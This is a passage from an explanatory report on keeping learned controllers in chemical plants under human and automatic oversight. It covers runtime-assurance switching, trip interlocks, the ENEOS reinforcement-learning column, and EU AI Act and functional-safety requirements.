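The covariance is positive if the two tend to fail in the same situations. Suppose each fails 1% of the time on average. If their failures are unrelated, both fail together once in 10,000 cases. Now suppose they share a thermometer that is faulty 1% of the time, and each fails in half of those cases. If each still fails 1% of the time on average, both fail together about once in 400 cases, or 25 times as often.

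A controller and its monitor can fail together even if they come from different companies. If both are learned models trained on the same plant records, they will probably miss some of the same unusual conditions. Ghanem argues that fixed checks don't share a learned model's blind spots, at least for the kinds of fault they cover. A pressure trip, for example, uses neither the controller's thermometer nor its training data.

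### Switching while the fallback can still recover

A trip stops production, so it helps to have a safeguard that acts first. In runtime assurance, a monitor watches the main controller and hands over to a simpler, better-verified fallback controller. The best-known version is Simplex. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes it as an architecture for process-control systems in which engineers certify the monitor and the fallback in advance. The main controller then doesn't need to be certified.

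The monitor has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still work. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) calls a state recoverable if the fallback can keep the process within its limits from then on. At each control step, the monitor calculates what could happen if the main controller ran for one more step and the fallback then took over. If any possible outcome breaks a limit, the fallback takes over immediately.

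On the reactor, suppose a bad decision makes the temperature rise by 3°C a minute and the fallback needs four minutes to arrest the rise. If the temperature keeps climbing at the full rate until then, the latest safe switching temperature is

$$T_{\text{switch}}=180-3\times4=168\,^{\circ}\text{C}.$$

If the switch has to wait ten more minutes for a person to approve it, the figure becomes

$$T_{\text{switch}}=180-3\times(4+10)=138\,^{\circ}\text{C}.$$

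This is 12 degrees below the reactor's normal temperature, so the person would have to start responding four minutes before the rise began. If the temperature rises only half a degree a minute, the same wait lowers the switching temperature from 178°C to 173°C, and there is time to ask someone. A fixed switching point of 168°C would switch control 10 degrees too early in the slower case, so a monitor that predicts the temperature is better than one that compares it with a single number.

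The 168°C figure also has no allowance for error. If the deviation from 150°C grows exponentially with a time constant of six minutes, the temperature is rising by 3°C a minute at 168°C, as before, but it reaches 185°C four minutes later, so the switch would have to come by about 165°C. If the thermometer might read two degrees low, the switch would have to come by a reading of about 163°C.

The monitor must also allow for the most harmful action the main controller could take before the next check. If the controller could shut the cooling valve within a 30-second step and raise the temperature by 8°C a minute, the reactor would warm by 4°C before the fallback took over. Limiting the valve's speed so that the temperature rises by no more than 3°C a minute would cut this to 1.5°C. Tight limits on the controller's actions therefore let the monitor leave it in control for longer.

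A fallback controller needs some spare capacity when it takes over. *Learning When to Act* (2026) sets its switching threshold below the point where the fallback would already be at full power. Suppose the reactor's fallback holds the cooling valve 40% open at 150°C and opens it by another 2.5 percentage points for each degree above that. The valve would be 85% open at 168°C and fully open at 174°C, so a fallback that took over at 174°C could not open it any further.

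The fallback's capacity can also change over time. If deposits in the cooling jacket lengthen the recovery from four minutes to six, the monitor has to switch to the fallback by 162°C, and it will switch too late if it is still set to four minutes. The plant needs to test the fallback regularly and update the recovery time in the monitor.

A similar problem arises when several controllers share equipment. If two reactors each have a fallback that needs 60% of the same cooling supply, either can recover alone, but both cannot recover at once. The component-based version of Simplex addresses this by specifying what each component guarantees and what it assumes about the others, so engineers can check that the assumptions are compatible.

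*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes systems that, instead of relying on a fallback certified in advance, keep computing a safe path from the current state and can revert to the latest one at any time. On the reactor, the monitor would accept a new target only after finding a sequence of valve moves that could still bring the temperature down. Other designs correct the main controller's action gradually instead of switching. If the controller requests 30% cooling but at least 45% is needed for safety, the valve is set to 45%. This disturbs production less, but operators should see how often it happens, because a controller that needs constant correction may have a faulty model.

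All these designs depend on the monitor working. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* notes that the original Simplex guarantee holds only if the monitor and the fallback run in every control cycle. If they share a computer with the learned controller and that computer freezes, all three stop, so the separate trip is still necessary.

Unnecessary switching is the other drawback. A cautious fallback might run the reactor at lower output, and a monitor with a wide margin will switch to it often. In Zhang's grid simulation, for example, the conventional optimiser had to take over in most episodes to prevent most of the harm. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes attempts to reduce unnecessary switching, including one that passes some information from the safe controller to the complex one.

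### Authority in one direction

Under the UK nuclear principles that ONR applies, operators can start a safety function but "cannot negate a correct safety system action". During the half hour that the nuclear convention reserves for diagnosis, operators should be unable to turn off or turn down a working safety system while the protection signal that triggers it is still active. They may act early for commercial reasons if the plant's owner can show that doing so won't cancel a correct safety action.

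A design that followed this rule would have kept the emergency pumps at Three Mile Island running while the pressure remained low. The rule makes it harder for operators to cancel a shutdown than to start one because wrongly cancelling a shutdown may destroy the plant, while an unnecessary shutdown loses production.

But the automatic action may be wrong, and the rule then appears to stop operators from correcting it. ONR's guidance answers part of this objection. If the safety system fails to start or does too little, operators must be free to restore it or reach a safe state another way, even in the first 30 minutes. They therefore need instruments that show whether plant conditions have required the system to act, whether it has worked correctly, and whether conditions have gone beyond what it was proved to handle. The relief-valve light at Three Mile Island did not meet this need because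 it did not show whether the valve had closed.

A false trip is harder to deal with. A stuck thermometer can keep sending a shutdown signal, and a lock that lasts as long as the signal will keep the false trip in place. Operators usually make false signals rare by having several sensors vote. Suppose that in a year each sensor has a 1% chance of signaling a false trip and a 1% chance of missing a real need for one. If the sensors fail independently, the combinations compare as follows.

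| Sensors that must call for a trip | Chance of a false trip | Chance of a missed trip |
|---|---|---|
| The only sensor | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Both of two | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Two-out-of-three voting is much better than a single sensor at avoiding both false trips and missed trips, and an operator can't improve on it by cancelling trips unless they have evidence that the sensors don't provide.

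Voting doesn't help when the sensors are right but the action is wrong for the situation. The schemes that disconnected customers in the Iberian blackout may be an example. A lock is therefore easiest to justify where the state after a trip is safe whatever caused the trip, as is often true of stopping the feed to a reactor.

The operator should still be able to turn off the learned controller at any time and for any reason, because doing so leaves the ordinary control loops and the trip in place.

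### When a sudden stop is dangerous

In some processes, switching everything off is hazardous. If a reactor's emergency stop cut power to the whole unit, it would stop the cooling pump and the stirrer along with the feed, and the material already in the vessel would keep reacting. Each piece of equipment therefore needs its own safe state. In this reactor, the feed valve should close, the cooling valve should open, and the stirrer should keep turning.

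Gary Rathwell, an engineer with more than 40 years' experience, describes a more extreme case in PERA's *Lessons Learned for AI in Plants*. By 1980, advanced digital control could stabilise a high-pressure polyethylene reactor better than operators could. If that control failed, an operator couldn't correct the pressure fast enough to prevent a violent release. Such releases were known to break windows a mile away. A shutdown interlock or "kill switch" would probably have destroyed the building that housed the ethylene compressor and killed everyone inside.

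The engineers addressed this with fast automatic sequences that returned the unit to a safe state. Each sequence first identified the plant's condition, then ramped the pressure down, held it, or resumed high-pressure circulation. Rathwell uses the example to argue against treating a kill switch as a universal requirement for AI in plants. It is one engineer's recollection, but it shows that a stop button's effectiveness can depend on the sequence it starts.

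A gradual shutdown takes longer than a sudden one, so the switching temperature must be lower. If the reactor at 150°C needs 20 minutes to ramp down safely, the ramp-down must start by 170°C when the temperature is rising by 0.5°C a minute. At 3°C a minute, it would have to start at 120°C, but the reactor is already hotter than that. No 20-minute sequence could protect it, so the plant would need faster cooling or a smaller inventory of reactive material.

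### Passing control to a person and back

When an operator switches a valve from automatic to manual, it should stay where it is until the operator moves it. Control systems do this by starting the manual setting at the last automatic value. Engineers call this bumpless transfer.

The return to automatic control takes more care. A controller that responds to the present error $e$ and to an accumulated term $I$ sends the valve

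$$u=K e+I.$$

Suppose the operator has opened the cooling valve to 70% by hand, the reactor is two degrees too hot, and the gain $K$ is 5 percentage points per degree. If $I$ still has its old value of 40, the controller will calculate 50% and the valve will jump from 70% to 50% just when the reactor needs cooling. To prevent this, the system resets the accumulated term at the moment of transfer:

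$$I=u_{\text{manual}}-K e=70-10=60.$$

The controller then starts at 70% and adjusts from there. A predictive or learned controller needs the same treatment. If it uses past valve positions to choose its next move, it must receive the positions the operator set, not the ones it would have chosen.

A smooth transfer can still be dangerous. If the temperature is rising by 3°C a minute and the valve holds its position while the operator takes two minutes to understand the situation, the reactor heats up by 6°C. It is usually safer to pass control from the learned controller to the ordinary temperature loop first. The operator can then choose a target temperature, and take over the valve only if the loop has also failed.

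The plant also needs a rule for restoring the learned controller. If the learned controller resumed control as soon as the temperature fell below the switching point, the two controllers could alternate every few minutes. The reactor might, for example, switch to the fallback at 168°C and allow a return only after half an hour below 155°C. An operator should also find out what caused the switch before the return, because a controller with a faulty model will repeat the same error.

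### The ENEOS Materials column

Many of these protections appear in the best-documented case of a learned model directly controlling a chemical plant, at ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports a talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at the company. Yokogawa, which supplied the AI, sponsored the coverage. The other main source is the two companies' press releases, so nearly all the evidence comes from organisations with an interest in the project's success.

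At the Yokkaichi plant, a distillation column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Operators were adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. Rain or snow could upset the column by suddenly changing the air temperature. ENEOS chose the column because neither PID loops nor predictive control had solved the problem. Sakura said the company didn't want to replace conventional control where it already worked well.

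The project began in August 2020, when the plant still belonged to JSR. The team built a simulator of the plant and trained a reinforcement-learning controller on it. Yokogawa (2022) lists the checks that followed. Engineers first used past operating data to examine whether the controller was stable and what it would have done when problems occurred. They then gave it live data and checked whether the product would meet its specification and whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. If its behaviour was hard to explain or the energy saving was unclear, the team went back to training it.

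For the next six months, operators reviewed the controller's recommendations and manually entered the ones they accepted. At one recommendation every 15 minutes, they would have had about 17,500 chances to disagree. The setting favoured human review because the process was slow and the operators had been making the same decisions themselves. But their review wasn't fully independent. Ghanem points out that people who see a machine's answer before forming their own view are more likely to share its errors. The accounts also don't report how many recommendations were rejected, which would have been the most useful evidence about the controller's error rate.

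The controller then moved the valves itself for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022, with no manual takeover and no product outside its specification. Sakura said the key principle was that the AI model was never the only safety barrier. Fixed rules limited the controller's actions, and the plant's existing alarms and interlocks stayed active. Operators could stop the AI and return to conventional operation, and the companies had planned how to respond to an AI malfunction.

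After a scheduled maintenance shutdown, the test resumed and ran for most of a year. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the controller kept working as outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C, and that the same model still worked after modifications to the plant. Steam use and the related carbon dioxide emissions were 40% lower than under manual control. The comparison covers only the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, and it doesn't show how much a better conventional controller might have saved. ENEOS formally adopted the system in March 2023. According to Sakura, it has run for more than four years without problems caused by the model.

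If takeovers occur at random at a constant rate, 35 days without one shows, with 95% confidence, only that they happen less than about once every 12 days on average. Four years without a model-related problem is much stronger evidence, showing by the same calculation that such problems happen less than about once every 16 months. That is an impressive record for routine control, but it can't show how the controller would behave in a rare emergency, so the limits and interlocks have to cover that case.

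Operators may lose manual skill when the automation works well for a long time. The fallback depends partly on that skill, so the plant would have to maintain it through simulator sessions or planned periods of manual operation.

### Direct AI control beyond one column

Yokogawa now sells this kind of control as a standard function. Its press release *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (17 November 2026) announced a new version of CENTUM, the system that connects a plant's controllers to its operators' screens. The new version supports "AI control" and "AI estimation" and went on sale two days later.

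Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), a machine-written news article, reports that an AI block runs inside the field controller, the device that executes the ordinary control loops. Operators supervise it from their usual screens, as they would a PID loop. A separate station runs the estimation function, which calculates product quality from temperatures, pressures and flows and shows how much each measurement contributes. If this description is accurate, operators should already be familiar with the action needed to stop the AI. But a failure of the field controller could disable both the AI and the ordinary loops, so the trip would need separate hardware.

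PTQ's *REFINING INDIA 2025* (2025) describes how Yokogawa prepares such controllers for customers. Yokogawa uses deep learning to build a simulator from two years of process history supplied by the customer, then trains a controller on it with reinforcement learning. This could be much quicker than building a simulator from the plant's design. But two years of records may contain few or no serious upsets, and the simulator is likely to be least accurate during such upsets.

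In 2018 Google reported that a learned system was directly controlling the cooling in several of its data centres, making a new decision every five minutes. The system discarded actions it was unsure about, and the local control system checked the rest against safety constraints. Operators could return to conventional control at any time. An earlier version had only made recommendations, but operators found that carrying them out took too much effort. This example doesn't involve Yokogawa, but it is also a company's account of its own system, since Google was both the developer and the user.

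Such cases are still unusual. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026) attributes the rarity of reinforcement learning in process control to the lack of a way to certify trained controllers. It proposes a test to decide, before a controller goes into service, whether to deploy it or keep a PID or predictive controller. Its main measures include the rate of false approvals and the cost of certification, and its test cases are a simulated papermaking process and the Tennessee Eastman plant. Such a test could replace some of ENEOS's case-by-case judgement, but it covers only the conditions in its simulations, so runtime protection would still be necessary.

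### Suppliers that keep AI advisory

Other suppliers prefer to leave control with the operator. Emerson's *Industrial AI Is Improving Operator Decision‑Making Without Taking Control* (2026) argues that taking control away from operators adds unnecessary risk. The company's Ovation Virtual Advisor answers questions in ordinary language, using manuals, system history and plant-specific knowledge. It also detects problems in the control system's own computers, such as low memory, and suggests remedies, but it doesn't change the control logic. In July 2026 Emerson added AI agents, which Automation World's *Emerson Expands Ovation AI Portfolio with New Intelligent Agents* (2026) likewise describes as helping operators resolve issues faster.

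Yokogawa's and Emerson's approaches conflict less than their marketing suggests. Searching manuals during a fault suits an advisory system, since the operator still has to decide what to do. The ENEOS column needed a small valve adjustment every 15 minutes, day and night, and operators gained little by making each one themselves. Yokogawa also offers AI that only suggests setpoints to operators, and Emerson describes fully autonomous operation as a longer-term goal.

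An AI that only advises has the simplest fallback, because operators can ignore it and leave the plant under its existing control. But every action has to wait for the operator to respond, which made good advice less useful during the formaldehyde plant's alarm flood. An advisory system also still needs limits. If the reactor's limits apply only to targets that the AI sends directly, an operator who types in a recommended 170°C will bypass them. The same checks should apply whoever enters the value, with a deliberate extra step for an operator who has good reason to exceed the limits.

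## What laws and standards require

Few laws specify how far a plant may let a machine act without a person. The most detailed is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. It requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, but under amendments made in 2026, this requirement will not apply to any industrial controller before December 2027.

### When a controller counts as high-risk

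A controller can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a safety component of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as pressure equipment or a gas appliance, if the product needs an independent safety assessment. Or it may be a safety component used to run digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The second category does not include chemical production, so the reactor in the earlier examples would come under the Act only through its equipment, for instance if the controller were a safety component of a pressure vessel.

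*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act, defines a safety component as a component that is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure may endanger them. Software that only improves performance or efficiency doesn't count unless its failure would endanger health and safety, so a supplier can't avoid the rules just by calling a controller an optimiser.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published two months before the amendments, treat software that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently as a safety component if its failure could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide, even though efficiency is not a safety function. The danger must be more than a theoretical possibility. The draft counts "timing or latency errors" as malfunctions, so a language model that chooses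 the right cooling setting too late could also be a safety component.

Limits and independent trips may therefore affect a controller's legal status as well as its safety. If a learned controller can move a temperature target by only a few degrees and an independent trip stops the feed, its supplier can argue that a failure would not endanger anyone. For this reason, the law firm Paul, Weiss advises suppliers to consider guardrails against realistic failures. Under the draft, however, a trip may not always be enough.

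For critical infrastructure, McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* points out a further condition in the draft. The company using the system must be one that its government has designated as a critical entity under a separate EU directive. The same software could be high-risk at one water company and not at another. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives these draft examples:

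| AI system | High-risk? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Yes | Supports critical functions |
| Senses pressure in a drinking-water system | Yes | Is a safety component in the water supply |
| Warns a grid control room of likely outages | No | Is one precaution among several |
| Forecasts imbalances on a grid | No | Has no direct link to harm |
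| Predicts maintenance needs on a gas pipeline | No | Separate safety systems keep working |

The first and third examples are hard to tell apart because both systems alert a person to trouble on the grid. The Commission adds that a mistaken warning would not itself cause an outage, which is true of false alarms but leaves out missed detections. CISA warns in its guidance on AI in industrial systems that operators who rely too much on AI can miss safety information the AI failed to detect.

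There is also some doubt about whether AI that controls infrastructure counts as high-risk. Recital 55 of the Act describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure but aren't needed for it to function. On that description, an AI alarm on a power grid could be high-risk while the AI that controls the grid is not, although the controller could do more harm. The amended Article 6 supports treating the controller as high-risk too, because it covers any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety. An article normally carries more weight than a recital. The Commission's draft examples also count AI that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, but they include no AI that controls the supply of electricity, gas, water or heating.

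### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the Act covers human oversight. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The supplier must deliver the system in a form that enables them, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

1. understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies;
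2. remain aware that they may rely on it too much;
3. interpret its output correctly;
4. decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output, in any particular situation;
5. intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state.

The supplier can build the oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the plant to carry out, or do both. The measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. Under Article 26, the plant must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

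The second item may have little effect. A supplier could try to meet it with a warning in the manual, but in the spacecraft life-support experiment, people who had only heard that an aid could fail checked it less thoroughly than people who had seen it fail. The 2026 amendments also relaxed the Act's general duty on AI training. Companies must support their staff's understanding of AI but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

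If a plant buys an AI adviser that is not high-risk and connects it directly to equipment in a way that makes it high-risk, the plant legally becomes the provider and takes on the supplier's duties, even if it didn't mean to. The original supplier must then share technical documents and known failure modes, unless it had clearly ruled out such a change.

### When the duties begin

| Date | What starts to apply |
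|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The EU's new Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for AI in critical infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, and the latest date for equivalent rules on machinery |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

Other systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers the whole model, not just the units already sold, so a supplier that sells one unit of a grid controller in November 2027 can keep selling identical units for years without meeting Article 14.

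The rules are less clear when a plant retrains an older controller. A recital in the original Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", broadly a change that the supplier did not plan for in its first conformity assessment. But a controller sold before the duties began may never have had such an assessment.

The EU postponed the duties partly because the technical standards were late. A company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management. Plants therefore still have no harmonised standard for human oversight to help them decide, for example, how much time to give an operator to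 intervene.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only give the EU more time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. The delay creates a different problem for industrial control, because companies can install learned controllers for another year or more before any of them has to meet Article 14.

### Machinery that changes its own behaviour

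The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, sets rules for control systems with "self-evolving behaviour". Such a system must not make a machine act outside its defined task and movement space. It must allow data about safety-related decisions to be recorded, and companies must keep that data for a year. It must be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. An independent body must assess any machine learning with self-evolving behaviour that performs a safety function.

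These rules clearly cover a controller that keeps learning during operation. It is less clear whether they cover one that engineers train in advance and then leave unchanged, as ENEOS did for its distillation column. The rules also apply only to machinery, which generally means equipment with powered moving parts, such as a compressor or a robot but not a plain reaction vessel.

The 2026 amendments took machinery out of the direct scope of Article 14. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, notes that the effect will depend on what those requirements contain. Until they apply, a factory robot with a learned controller will have to stay within its defined task, but its supplier will not have to meet the detailed list in Article 14.

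### Guidance from cyber and nuclear regulators

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners is advice, so a plant breaks no law by ignoring it. Its recommendations are more specific to plants than the AI Act's requirements. The main ones are to use AI in an advisory role where possible, require human approval of active control, keep a way to return to conventional or manual operation, and not let large language models make safety decisions.

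The guidance also lists ways AI can make its human supervisors less effective. False alarms from AI can distract operators and cause needless shutdowns. When a model's reasoning is hard to follow, staff take longer to find and correct its errors. Operators may lose the skill to run equipment by hand. The agencies also warn about model drift, in which a model becomes less accurate because the plant no longer resembles the model's training data. If a plant's only safeguard is an operator in the loop, that safeguard could therefore weaken while the model becomes less accurate.

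The agencies' guidance concentrates on machine learning, language models and AI agents, but they define AI broadly enough to include ordinary programmed logic and some safety instrumented systems. Their wording therefore needs some care when applied to fast equipment. Requiring a person to approve every active decision would make no sense for an automatic trip, which exists because people react too slowly.

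In 2024, the Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It sets no binding requirements and does not replace existing nuclear rules, such as the UK convention of allowing half an hour before relying on operators. The regulators judge an AI system by how serious its failure would be and how much autonomy it has, so an AI that sorts maintenance reports needs far less protection than one that acts on a reactor. They recommend using established engineering principles, such as separation and several layers of defence, to contain failures whose probability is hard to estimate. They also treat how people and AI work together as part of the safety design.

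### Functional-safety standards

Functional safety is the part of a plant's safety that depends on equipment, such as a trip, working correctly. IEC 61508, the general standard behind the process industry's IEC 61511, defines four integrity levels for safety functions. The 2010 edition lists using AI to correct faults as "not recommended" at the upper three, and a designer who uses it there anyway has to explain why.

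ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop the first class under existing safety standards. The second needs additional methods, and no known set of methods is sufficient for the third. The report also grades how closely the AI is involved in safety, from level A, where it is part of a safety function, to level D, where it is separated enough not to affect one.

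A learned controller with an independent trip would be at level C if its mistakes indirectly affected safety by making the trip necessary more often, though it is easy to mistake for level D. Suppose the trip fails once in a hundred demands and the reactor needs it once in ten years under conventional control, which gives one accident in a thousand years. If the learned controller makes mistakes that require the trip once a year, the rate rises to one accident in a hundred years, although the trip itself is unchanged.

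TR 5469 is a technical report, so it describes methods but sets no requirements for plants to meet. ISO and the IEC have been developing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. Until plants can apply such requirements, the safest course is to keep the trip system conventional and limit how often the AI's actions lead to a trip.

### Whether limits can replace a person

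An operator can't approve each movement of a cooling valve, so for fast control the legal question is whether limits set in advance are enough. The wording of Article 14 gives some support to both answers.

The article does not require a person to approve every action. It lets suppliers build oversight measures into the system and match them to its autonomy. The one exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must confirm each result before anyone acts on it, except in some cases. That rule would be largely unnecessary if every high-risk system needed a person's approval for each decision. Recital 73 of the Act also mentions built-in constraints that the system can't override, and the Machinery Regulation similarly confines a machine to its defined task.

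People must be able to oversee the system while it is in use and to reverse its output in a particular situation. An engineer who set a temperature limit last year can't do either. Recital 73 also calls for the system to respond to its human operator. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Cornelia Kutterer, a researcher at Université Grenoble Alpes, suggests taking cues from EU data-protection law, which requires "meaningful" human involvement in automated decisions. That law covers decisions about individuals, such as whether to grant a loan, which usually leave time for a person to think, so it is a reasonable model for an hourly change of target but a poor one for valve movements.

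The same article reports a concern that human overseers don't always judge AI decisions well, partly because it isn't always clear how a model reached its result. If so, requiring more approvals would add delay without catching many errors. It would be better to give operators fewer decisions and more time for each.

Article 14 most plausibly allows a human on the loop, provided the operator has a real chance to intervene. No court has tested this reading, because the duty has not yet begun. On the reactor, the rate limit described earlier gives the operator time to reverse a wrong target while the change is still small. Without the limit, the ordinary control loop could begin acting on the full error within seconds. The operator would have the same stop button with or without the limit, but only the design with the limit would give effective oversight.

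A protective relay acts within tens of milliseconds, too fast for anyone to intervene first. If such a relay used AI and counted as high-risk, human oversight would have to mean testing it, choosing its settings and taking it out of service. The words "appropriate and proportionate" probably allow this kind of oversight.

The same wording may be needed to reconcile Article 14 with nuclear practice. The article gives operators the power to override the system's output, while the UK nuclear rule described earlier prevents them from cancelling a correct safety action. A designer could satisfy both by letting the operator switch off an AI controller but not a trip that plant conditions still require. The article's requirement for a safe state also fits the polyethylene reactor, where stopping the system safely meant starting an automatic sequence instead of cutting the power.

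### Who answers for a bad override

The AI Act places its duties on companies. The supplier is responsible if a system gives operators no effective way to intervene, and the plant is responsible if it assigns someone who lacks the training or authority to intervene. Either can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. The Act doesn't define when an individual operator's override is too late or unreasonable.

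The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, in products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If a defective controller and a late override together injure someone, the operator's delay doesn't reduce the compensation the manufacturer owes the victim, though the manufacturer may be able to recover part of it from the plant. The directive doesn't cover damage to property used only for business, so a company whose own reactor is damaged must rely on its contract or on national law.

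Nuclear law is clearer about who is liable. Under the Paris Convention, which covers much of western Europe, the company that runs a nuclear installation is liable for nuclear damage to others. Victims don't have to show whether the damage was caused by a faulty controller, a late override or a wrongful one.

After the Three Mile Island accident, the plant's owner sued the reactor's designer for failing to pass on the lessons of the earlier incident at Davis-Besse. The companies settled in 1983 during the trial, so the court never decided how to divide responsibility for the mistaken override between the designer and the people it had not warned.
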